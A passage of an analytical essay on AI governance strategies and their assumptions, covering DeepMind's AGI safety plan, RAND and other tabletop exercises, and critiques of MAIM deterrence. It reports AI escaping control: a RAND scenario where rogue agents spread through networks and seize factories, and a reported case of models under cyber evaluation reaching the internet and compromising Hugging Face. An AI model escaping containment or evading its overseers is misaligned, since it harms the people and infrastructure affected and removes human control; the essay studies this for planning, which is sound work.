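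The study also helps to separate real disagreements from apparent ones. The 24 scholars and the sponsors of SB 1047 worried about catastrophic risks, but the scholars wanted licences, which the bill did not include. The bill would have required companies that rent out computing power to keep records on their customers, which the scholars did not propose. A legislator who grouped them together because of their shared fears would misjudge what each would support. CSET's *Summary of "AI Governance at the Frontier"* adds that proposals that seem incompatible may share assumptions.

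An appendix to the study sorts assumptions into four categories and explains how they depend on one another:

- Factual assumptions concern the state of the world, such as whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe.
- Capacity assumptions concern people's expertise and resources.
- Mechanism assumptions concern whether a technique is feasible and effective.
- Normative assumptions concern values and how the world ought to be.

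A mechanism is worth having only if the problem it targets is real, so mechanism assumptions depend on factual ones. The claim that government should oversee frontier AI is normative, but it also depends on government having the resources to do so. Narayanan and colleagues suggest looking for sets of assumptions that must all be true at once, though they leave that analysis to others.

The categories would help a planner estimate a plan's odds because they suggest an order for the assumptions. For the Illinois law, a planner could first estimate the chance that the danger comes from large companies, then the chance of finding good auditors if so, and then the chance that the auditors' reports change what companies do. Normative assumptions don't fit this sequence. No event in 2029 could show that government ought not to oversee AI, so that assumption has no signpost. The dependence can also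 run in the opposite direction, since legislators who believe that government should oversee AI are more likely to pay for the staff.

### Google DeepMind's list

Analysts have less to guess at when authors write down their own assumptions. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They have in mind AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan deals with people who misuse AI and with AI systems that knowingly act against their developer's intent. It has five core assumptions:

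1. Developers will keep using the current approach, which combines more computing power and data with learning, search and better algorithms.
2. AI will not stop improving when it reaches the level of the most capable people.
3. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, and it could plausibly be by 2030.
4. AI that automates research could speed up its own development.
5. General abilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

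DeepMind uses the assumptions about superhuman ability, early arrival and acceleration mostly to decide what to prepare for. For instance, because AGI could arrive soon, Shah and colleagues favour safety measures that a developer can add quickly to its existing methods. They don't explain what they would change if one of these three assumptions proved too pessimistic, but they hardly need to, because DeepMind would have wasted some effort and people would have more time to deal with the danger.

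Such an assumption needs little evidence, as the case for acceleration shows. Shah and colleagues use a model from the economics of growth. Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, so each doubling comes faster than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of r = 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. For four other fields, including computer vision, the median estimates were above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model is crude because it ignores the computing power that experiments need. These estimates don't establish whether progress would accelerate, but they are enough to make acceleration plausible, which is all the plan requires.

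The plan could fail if either of the other two assumptions is wrong. Shah and colleagues consider two ways the current approach might end. If it stops making progress before AI becomes dangerous, much of their research loses its relevance, but the danger also shrinks. If a different approach replaces it, many of their plans no longer apply and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" them.

DeepMind assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI abilities will not jump suddenly relative to inputs such as research effort. If this holds, the company can test its methods on each new model, correct its mistakes before the next one, and put off preparing for abilities that are still far away. The assumption sets no limit on speed in calendar time. Five years of progress in five months would be consistent with it, provided that AI systems had done five years' worth of research in those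 months.

Shah and colleagues can accept surprises that are moderate, rare and confined to narrow skills. They write that completely unpredictable jumps would make adequate protection economically infeasible, so they have no fallback for that case. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a critical commentary, calls the assumption "scary as all hell".

There is decent evidence for this assumption, though. Shah and colleagues searched for tasks on which a model had jumped from chance to more than 90% accuracy and found only a few. The two they describe occurred when computing power increased roughly tenfold or more. They also cite a study that predicted overall test scores across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Errors that large are acceptable for planning a product, but worrying when assessing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

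They also describe an event that could catch DeepMind unprepared. Someone outside the company might discover a new way of prompting or equipping a model already on sale, which would suddenly give its users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, says in the interview transcript *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* that the company's planning horizon is often between three months and five years. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that people would probably see problems coming. A horizon this short makes sense if they do, but otherwise the team will have put off work it needed to start now.

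Even this careful list has gaps. The paper's opening summary gives only four assumptions and leaves out the one about the current approach, although that assumption's failure could force the biggest rethink. Another assumption appears only in a discussion of misuse, where Shah and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to arise in frontier models from centralised development. If such abilities came instead from combining parts that are easy to reproduce, a criminal could rebuild any safeguarded part without its safeguards.

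### "Radical Optionality": four assumptions, or five

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a strategy for governments that don't know what kind of AI is coming. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well, including by hiring experts, testing models, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report on their most advanced systems. They define "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

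| Assumption | What they say about its failure |
|---|---|
| There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years | If progress levels off and such AI is clearly not coming, their policies become mostly redundant |
| Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm it will bring, or how best to govern it | Someone who is confident that strict rules would do more good than harm can reasonably want them now |
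| A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight | They offer no fallback, and compare having no rules at all to letting anyone buy nuclear weapons |
| Building the capacity to govern takes years, so governments can't wait | If transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing, preparation is no longer enough and governments may need to regulate at once |

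The second answer, in Bullock (2026), restates the case with a horizon of "say, 15 years or so". The longer horizon changes little, because the argument requires only a real possibility, and it is hard to think of an event before 2036 that would rule that out.

The fourth assumption connects this strategy to the CSET study, where four of the five proposals assume that government has the necessary talent. Winter and Bullock report that both the American government and the European Union are struggling to hire that talent, and they make hiring it the most important part of their plan.

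Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit, arguing that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth its cost if it has a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history. This argument accounts for the risk of wasting money, but not the risk of backfire. If the same measure also had a 5% chance of making the transition worse by the same amount, its expected benefit would be zero before subtracting its cost. Winter and Bullock tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures, and those they recommend seem fairly safe, but this calculation can't show that they are.

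They also assume, though their table of premises doesn't list it, that a government that waits until regulation is clearly needed will get clear evidence in time to act before the harm is done. This is close to DeepMind's assumption that abilities won't jump. Two plans from very different organisations could therefore both fail if a model is suddenly much more capable than anyone expected.

A reader commenting on Bullock's article argued that a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, which ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, makes it very difficult to build an expert staff there. If so, money and better hiring rules may not be enough.

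A preview version of Winter and Bullock's essay gave a longer list of five assumptions, including that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance. The published essay drops this assumption from the list but still uses a similar one. Winter and Bullock write there that nobody can determine scientifically whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and that they prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run.

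This matters little for the half of the strategy that builds up expertise, which makes sense whether AI turns out well or badly. It matters more for the other half, avoiding strict rules in the meantime, which makes much less sense if the risks are larger than the benefits, because a delay would then be worth having. Winter and Bullock reply that even supporters of an international ban should back the measures the two propose, because a ban has no realistic chance in the near future. They also expect research to continue in authoritarian states if democracies restrict it. Both replies are assumptions about politics that campaigners for an international halt are trying to make false.

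Shah and colleagues make a similar judgement, that AGI's benefits outweigh its risks if developers take proper precautions. They don't count this among their five core assumptions, but it is why their plan covers how to build AGI safely rather than whether to build it.

### Whose assumptions they are

A company that builds AI has an obvious reason not to ask that question. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, Holland Michel (2023) argues that assumptions go unexamined throughout AI policy. The paper, published by the London think tank Chatham House, draws on national AI strategies, bills, technical literature and an expert roundtable held in March 2022. It challenges four common assumptions: that AI is intelligent, that better AI requires more data, that states are in a race to develop it, and that AI itself can be ethical.

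Holland Michel argues that such assumptions survive because people repeat them and ignore contrary evidence, and that they serve "a narrow but powerful set of interests". They also crowd out people from poorer countries and people who prefer non-technical solutions. For instance, if policymakers believe engineers can build ethics into an AI system, they have less reason to consider reforming the organisation that uses it. Garibay-Petersen and Lorimer (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, study public statements by influential technology commentators and treat AI as a political concept that mobilises people.

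Some of the assumptions above fit this pattern. OpenAI's proposal left most oversight to industry, and the race assumption helps anyone who wants public money for AI or fewer rules. But campaigners and researchers have interests too. A legal institute may be right to assume that government will need more experts on AI law, but it would also benefit from that need.

Knowing who benefits from an assumption doesn't reveal whether it is true. Holland Michel's own paper illustrates this. It first challenged the belief that AI could eventually do any task that requires human intelligence, a belief that suits AI companies very well. It argued that AI had managed only narrow imitations of intelligence in narrow tasks and might remain ineffectual in some uses for many years. Over the following three years, the companies' self-serving assumption predicted AI's progress better than this argument did.

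Holland Michel accepts that policymakers can't do without assumptions and that some are useful, such as the assumption that any AI system may be biased against certain groups. Chatham House recommends in the same paper that policymakers say openly when a policy rests on an assumption, ask whom the assumption serves, and work out what happens if it fails. It also suggests war-gaming a policy's worst outcomes and hedging against them. Dewar and colleagues gave the Army similar advice thirty years earlier, but without the question of whom an assumption serves.

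Narayanan and colleagues see an assumption that many groups share as a chance to build a coalition, while Holland Michel sees it as one that people may have stopped checking. The right response depends on whether anyone can make the assumption true. If four proposals need auditors, a government can pay to train them, so the agreement is useful. But if everyone in a capital believes that a rival state will never accept limits on AI, spending money won't make that belief more accurate, and acting on it may stop anyone from asking the rival. The money would be better spent paying someone who doubts the assumption to test it.

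## Tabletop exercises on AI crises and AI races

In a tabletop exercise, players take official roles and respond to a scenario, usually within a few hours. An exercise can test a belief about a rival government by having people play that government and seeing what they do. It also tests a plan, because somebody has to carry it out. If the plan is for the government to step in when an AI model turns out to be dangerous, a player has to decide details that a strategy paper can leave out, such as who gives the order, under which law and on whose information.

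Suppose a player takes the role of the Illinois Attorney General in 2029. An auditor has reported that a developer ignored its own safety framework, and the developer will release its next model on Friday. The player tries to stop the release and discovers that the act gives the state no power to do so. A careful reader of the act would have known this, but people tend to read a law for what it does, and they are much more likely to notice a missing power when they urgently need it.

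### Crisis discussions and contests

In a facilitated crisis discussion, the players are all on the same side. A facilitator describes a disaster, the players debate what to do, and the organisers write down what they say. In a game with opposing teams, each team has its own goals, and its moves can ruin the others' plans.

Games also differ in whether players' choices have consequences. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, explain that in the simplest games, decisions only inform the discussion or lead to outcomes the designers fixed in advance. In more complex games, an adjudicator decides whether each move succeeds, sometimes with dice or a scoring matrix. A discussion can show that players don't know what to do or can't agree, but it can't show that their choice would fail, because nobody acts against it.

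RAND's exercises on AI are facilitated discussions, while Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race, has opposing teams. Neither includes a strategy red team in the strict sense of a group assigned to attack a particular plan. The rival teams in Intelligence Rising come close, since a team that wants to win has good reason to break a treaty that stands in its way. But they respond to whatever the other players propose during the game, and no one assigns them to find ways around a particular policy, such as an audit law.

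### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

Each RAND session takes two hours, needs no preparation, and is designed for ten to sixteen people. The players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. After the players debate it, the crisis usually worsens in a second turn. RAND writes the scenario beforehand, so the players' choices in the first turn can't prevent the second.

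RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025, when it published its first report on the series, according to Girven, one of the researchers involved. It has now held "hundreds" of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why RAND chose to rehearse crises. They think the effects of AGI are so uncertain that the United States is unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance, and that policy will instead develop as crises force the government to respond. This is a load-bearing assumption of the whole series. It may well be right, but it means sessions start after something has gone wrong, so they are poorly suited to testing a law meant to prevent it. Some sessions partly make up for this by asking the players at the end what anyone could have done earlier.

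**Two Moonshots** is the scenario closest to the case for export controls. US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in a companion report also titled *Infinite Potential*, summarise six runs.

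The players often called for capital investment and looser energy rules to help American companies move faster. They also saw opportunities to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. People who support export controls for the sake of safety assume that American developers will use a lead to be careful. In this exercise, an American company claimed to have reached AGI first, and players often wanted to go even faster. Their response is weak evidence of what a real government would do, because a scenario that opens with a Chinese sprint invites it, though a real government would probably hear about a Chinese sprint too.

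The players' reasons for disagreeing are more useful. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it. Whether the advantage would last is therefore a key question for both export controls and an international halt. The players wanted the government to be able to answer it quickly, but they had no ready way to check China's timetable or the company's claim.

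**Robot Insurgency** starts with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, for no known reason. Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in total.

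In the first turn, the right response depended on the culprit:

- If China was behind the attack, the players considered it an act of war, and wanted to act first to stop China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks.

A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. A plan to retaliate therefore assumes that someone can identify the attacker in time, and the players had no confidence that anyone could. They looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. These are hedging actions, and most would work better if taken before the attack.

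The players also doubted that they could contain the damage. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down infected machines but questioned whether the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, and foreign companies might have made many of the robots, so those companies would have to help. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since an AI that has taken over a robot may also control its software switch. In the second turn, the players looked for ways to counterattack, from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need to coordinate any of this.

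California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, was based on the assumption that a developer can shut its model down completely. In RAND's exercise Robot Insurgency, the agents run on other people's machines, where the developer may be unable to shut them down. The designers wrote this spread into the scenario, so the exercise isn't evidence that real agents could spread that far.

A much smaller escape has happened, however. *Red Kraken*, an article from the think tank CSIS about another tabletop exercise, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models undergoing a cyber evaluation had found a way onto the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models. In that case the developer disclosed whose models they were, whereas the players in the first turn of RAND's exercise had nobody to tell them whose models were involved.

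In **Viral Uplift**, a virus generated with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar biological weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts in a separate *Infinite Potential* report. The players' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it. They also had to weigh restricting AI models against acting against the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better outbreak surveillance, which would help with both AI-generated and natural viruses.

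This casts some doubt on plans that rely on controlling models. Audits and licences are based on the assumption that the developer is a good place to intervene, and the players' top priority, surveillance, works even if that assumption fails. But the players had just heard that a virus was spreading, so they had an obvious reason to want surveillance. They might have chosen differently if the scenario had begun a year earlier, with a company deciding whether to release the model.

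### An uncooperative national champion

A newer set of exercises is more directly relevant to audits. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used RAND's format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials acted as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer.

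The officials had no reliable way to assess the model, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Yearly compliance audits like those in Illinois would have helped them only a little, because a cabinet couldn't learn much from a spring report about a model that came out in the autumn. The officials wanted their own experts who could evaluate the model, and they saw public funding and government contracts as ways to make developers share more information.

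They were also reluctant to act against the company, because that meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. An official in the invented Illinois pre-mortem had the same worry. Audit laws depend on someone acting on a bad report, and a government that has invested in the developer may be unwilling to do so.

In the second turn, a competitor released a model with the same abilities, few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem, and international talks were too slow to help during the crisis. The officials also spent much of their time debating whether they were facing a national crisis. They concluded that governments should agree beforehand on thresholds, which Dewar and colleagues would have called signposts.

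Most of RAND's other scenarios put governments in charge, but one has players act as leaders of business and civil society, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential* (2026), a web page where the public can vote on statements about the scenario. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on five RAND exercises to question whether governments can manage the risks in time on their own. They suggest, for example, that insurers and large customers could demand safety measures before doing business with a developer. This would give Illinois a useful hedge, since an insurer can raise its prices without waiting for the legislature. They also used interviews and published research, so it is hard to know how much the exercises contributed.

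### What the scenarios have in common

Girven said that RAND would combine the results of its different scenarios, as did Smith and colleagues. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, an overview of research by the centre that runs the games, already reports one common finding, that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. This is sensible advice, but the format makes players almost certain to give it, because anyone with an hour to stop a disaster will wish that preparations had started earlier.

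The individual reports suggest that governments need experts who answer to them and can assess an unfamiliar AI system in days. The players in Two Moonshots couldn't judge technical claims about AGI. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted people who could quickly study a captured AI model and work out what it might do. The European officials wanted an independent evaluation of FlowGPT. Most of the proposals in the CSET study rest on the assumption that government has such experts. If the players are right, that assumption would fail in several different crises, and hiring these experts would be more valuable than it appears from any single scenario.

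This agreement would be more impressive if the exercises were independent, but RAND designed or helped to design all of them. In the American series, it also looks for the capabilities that players wish they had. Players have no fixed budget, so they don't have to say which ones they could do without. Smith and colleagues drew seven capabilities and five "playbooks", or plans for specific problems, from Robot Insurgency alone. At that rate, nine scenarios would produce 63 capabilities and 45 playbooks, though many would overlap.

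### Intelligence Rising: a race with rivals

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed the game Intelligence Rising, partly to explore possible futures and partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Its teams compete, so players can't simply agree on a wish list.

Two teams play governments, typically China and the United States, and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. The game works roughly like this:

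1. The teams negotiate. Each then chooses up to two policy actions, which it can describe in its own words, and decides what AI research to fund. It does so without knowing what the others have chosen, and may keep some of its choices secret.
2. The facilitator resolves all the moves together, using each team's budget and its scores for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. Dice settle some of the results.
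3. Research takes the teams up a "technology tree" towards radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.
4. A team that builds such an AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. If more than one team builds it, each of them rolls, and a single unsafe result is enough for the story to end badly.

Each team has its own victory conditions, but in some outcomes everyone loses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their lessons from 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

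Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI development or pursue it jointly, and players often cheated in those games. For example, a company might sign a treaty against advancing AI until the safety research was complete, then continue in secret. Teams often left negotiations until the last minutes, when they rarely found terms that both states could accept. Good endings were most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over the years of the game, and agreed on strict verification, but even then the ending usually depended on a dice roll.

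This is bad news for supporters of a halt, but there can "usually" be "at least one defection" even when most parties keep their word. If each of four parties has an 80% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, all four do so only 41% of the time (0.8^4). A halt can still work if inspectors can catch the one party that cheats. The game supports this, since a treaty was harder to break if the teams had put more effort into verification.

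Players in a tabletop exercise also know that the game will end. In theories of repeated games, people keep agreements largely because others can punish them later for cheating, but the other players can't retaliate within the game against someone who cheats in the final turn. Real governments have to deal with each other the following year, though a government that believed AGI would decide everything might feel that it was in the final turn too.

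Governments were mostly slow. Some were still dealing with misinformation while companies were trying to automate jobs on a large scale or build transformative AI. In some games, a government acted firmly on AI safety early on, then moved to other goals within the same afternoon. Players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, although companies often deceived their governments, especially on the American side. A similar loss of interest could weaken an audit law, because legislators have to keep funding it.

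The rules may explain some of the patterns, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues partly acknowledge.

| What tended to happen | Assumption it puts in doubt | How the rules may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to a treaty cheated | A signed halt will hold | The facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it wanted to cheat |
| Rivals stole research from the leader | A technological lead will last | Every team had a score for cyber power and could use it in secret |
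| The team in second place attacked the leader | A lead buys time for safety work | States could win by building up hard or cyber power |
| Governments reacted late | Regulators will act on early warnings | The designers had companies race ahead unless governments acted first |
| The American government struggled to nationalise AI companies | Washington can take over a company in an emergency | The facilitator could require extra checks, to represent opposition in Congress or the courts |

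The finding that governments fell behind is the most doubtful, because the designers built the game to make that happen unless governments planned ahead. It is still some evidence, since players could have planned ahead and most didn't. The thefts are more informative for someone who wants export controls, which may keep chips from a rival but don't stop it from stealing a finished model. In the game, thefts sometimes succeeded even when companies and governments had pooled their defences, though dice also decided those outcomes.

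Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The study relied on the memories of three facilitators, who had all helped create the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. They had also shared lessons with one another between games, so their impressions aren't independent. A fourth researcher prepared refresher notes from the forms and had each facilitator list answers separately before they compared them. This was a sensible precaution, but it couldn't make up for the missing reports.

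### Cooperation without a rival in the room

A Canadian workshop shows that it is easier to recommend cooperation when nobody has to play a government that refuses. On March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, gathered about 30 people in Ottawa, including security officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five scenarios for 2030 that the group discussed. The mildest was a stall in AI progress, and the most extreme was a superintelligence that nobody could control.

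In three of the five scenarios, the suggested response is international cooperation. The recommendations include a conditional halt, under which nobody may build AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge that avoiding the worst risks will probably require cooperation from every government with authority over the leading AI companies. They want other governments to lay the foundations for an agreement that the leading powers, if unwilling at first, could join later. This is a reasonable hedge, but it helps only if the leading powers change their minds in time.

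The workshop gives little evidence about whether they would. The organisers sent participants a background paper beforehand, and the report's main messages come from background literature as well as the discussion. Intelligence Rising is a stronger test of the same assumption, because a player on the Chinese team can reject the treaty.

### What games can show about a plan

Designers decide what goes wrong in an exercise, and they usually have a view of the subject beforehand. For example, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, held an exercise on AI and biology at the Munich Security Conference. It did so partly because it judged that bodies such as the Biological Weapons Convention are not agile enough (NTI, 2025). If the players struggled to use those bodies, the scenario might have been the cause.

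The number of runs is also small. Suppose all four groups in Robot Insurgency make the same choice. Even if RAND had picked the groups at random from everyone who might face such a crisis, the true share of groups that would choose this way could be as low as 47%, because four groups would then still all make that choice about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). If ten out of ten groups made the same choice, this lower limit would rise to 74%, and with 43 out of 43 it would rise to 93%. Language models could play thousands of rounds, but the results would only show how language models choose.

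RAND looked for players with experience of AI policy or national security, and invited others who had shown an interest in AI. Only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials, and in one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Five of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement worry about AI risk. Most of the other games were for groups that had arranged to play. Such players probably take the dangers more seriously than the average minister does.

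None of the in-person games took place in China. Chinese players may have joined some of them, or one of the eight remote games, but the Chinese leaders in Intelligence Rising were probably played mostly by Westerners, based on their own idea of such leaders. The finding that Chinese companies and their government "effectively" act as one could reflect what players had read in the news. If so, the players made a mistake similar to the one American officials made about Japan in 1941.

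For these reasons, the share of games that ended in war or a broken treaty is not an estimate of how likely either is. How players' beliefs led to their choices may apply better outside the games. In Two Moonshots, the number of players who wanted an understanding with China depended on whom RAND invited. But the link between wanting an understanding and players' views of AI safety could well hold for other people too, and campaigners for a halt can use it to decide which belief to try to influence.

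RAND defends its games as "not prediction but preparedness", in Girven's words, and Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related. This defence holds for finding gaps in plans. If a plan requires officials to shut down thousands of robots, and nobody can say who has the authority or the means to do it, one run is enough to reveal the problem, just as one surprise attack was enough to reveal a weakness in Millennium Challenge 2002. RAND set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026. The fact that those dates passed without such an attack doesn't fill the gap in planning.

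However, players may not know everything the government knows. A junior analyst, for example, may be unaware of an existing shutdown plan. The strongest evidence from Robot Insurgency comes from the fourth run, where all eleven players were current or former officials, and they too questioned whether a large shutdown was feasible. Even they may have been out of date, and a real cabinet secretary has staff who can look things up. RAND could settle many of these questions by asking the relevant agency after the exercise whether the plan exists.

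The defence also works less well when a government has to choose between gaps. Officials can discover without a forecast that they lack backup communications, disease surveillance and people who understand AI models. But to decide which to pay for first, they need at least a rough idea of how likely each crisis is, or they can start with whatever helps in most of them. An exercise may also make a question more precise, even if it settles nothing. Breaking Defense (2026) reports on a US Army exercise in which executives from 14 technology companies and members of US Cyber Command faced an enemy whose AI kept adapting its cyberattacks. The exercise did not definitively settle how far to let defensive AI act by itself. But one of the Army's advisers came away asking whether the right amount of human control is different in wartime, which is a better question than whether humans should be in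 control.

Smith and colleagues propose a more rigorous use of their scenario, in which future runs may give players a capability that earlier groups lacked, such as rapid identification of the attacker, to see whether it helps. This would be an experiment if RAND randomly assigned groups to play with or without the capability, and because a session takes two hours, RAND could run a fair number of them. Illinois could test its audit law the same way by giving half the groups a state team that can test models and the other half only last year's audit report. It should also put a few lawyers and former AI company staff in another room, with instructions to get the model released by Friday.

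## Written critiques and failure stories aimed at particular AI strategies

Most criticism of AI strategies is written. Anyone who has read a published strategy can write a critique of it, while a tabletop exercise needs a dozen people and an afternoon. Critics choose which weaknesses to write about, and some favour a rival plan, so the number of objections is a poor measure of a strategy's quality. The exchange between critics and strategists is more useful, because readers can see which objections the strategists answer, which they concede and which they don't address.

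### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Few AI strategies have attracted as many detailed critiques as the one that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They use "superintelligence" for AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that builds it first might dominate every other state or lose control of the AI, and that rivals will sabotage the project rather than wait to find out which. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and want governments to make it stable enough to deter any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance".

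The sabotage would escalate in steps, each giving the other side a chance to back down. A rival might first corrupt a training run in secret, then move on to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, describes the aim as holding off a destabilising race for some years, until states can move to limits they can verify.

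The name MAIM echoes mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. For instance, a missile launch is unmistakable, the target can see it coming and knows who sent it, and enough of the target's own missiles will survive to hit back. They judge that four of the features are missing for AI and the other three are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by pre-emption, so a state doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if nobody can trace the sabotage. That reply deals with some of the seven features, but rivals would still have to see each other's progress, recognise when it had gone too far, and act in time with enough force to matter.

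Progress in AI is hard to see from outside. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that better algorithms could be just as important. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than the leading American ones. It surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

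A government can also see a threat that isn't there. It might, for example, conclude that a rival is preparing to build superintelligence when the rival is stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real attempts are rare. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a real attempt in any year, and that spies notice 80% of real attempts but also raise the alarm in 10% of the years without one. An alarm would then be right only about 30% of the time, since 0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.3. These figures are invented, but a 30% chance of being right would be a poor basis for attacking a nuclear power.

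Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. To improve it, they propose that states check where one another's chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that this is circular. A state is supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but it doesn't know when to carry out the threat until it can inspect. It could threaten other targets instead, such as ordinary data centres, but that would be closer to blackmail.

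Agreeing on a line is no easier. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research entirely by themselves. MIRI objects that a company can approach this line in small steps, none of which justifies an attack. If AI does 60% of a company's research this year and 70% next year, it is hard to say which percentage would justify a war. The line also comes very late, because a rival has almost no margin for error once the fleet is running. An earlier line would have to cover most frontier AI, since a model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at AI research.

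Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. But everyone notices a blackout, whereas AIs could take over most of a company's research without any outsider knowing. A worse problem, which Wildeford and Delaney had already pointed out, is that the same American threat could deter China from sabotaging American data centres, which MAIM needs China to be willing to do.

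David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argued that automated research could run its course in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. Mazarr, who works at RAND and wrote an earlier critique of MAIM with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, expects something slower still. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr describes a thousand small and uneven advances, with no single moment at which one side could dominate the other. Taken together, these criticisms imply that MAIM needs progress slow enough for a rival to act in time but fast enough to give it a good reason to attack.

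The strategy also depends on sabotage working. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI notes that developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and that even the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have. Hendrycks and Khoja counter that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax.

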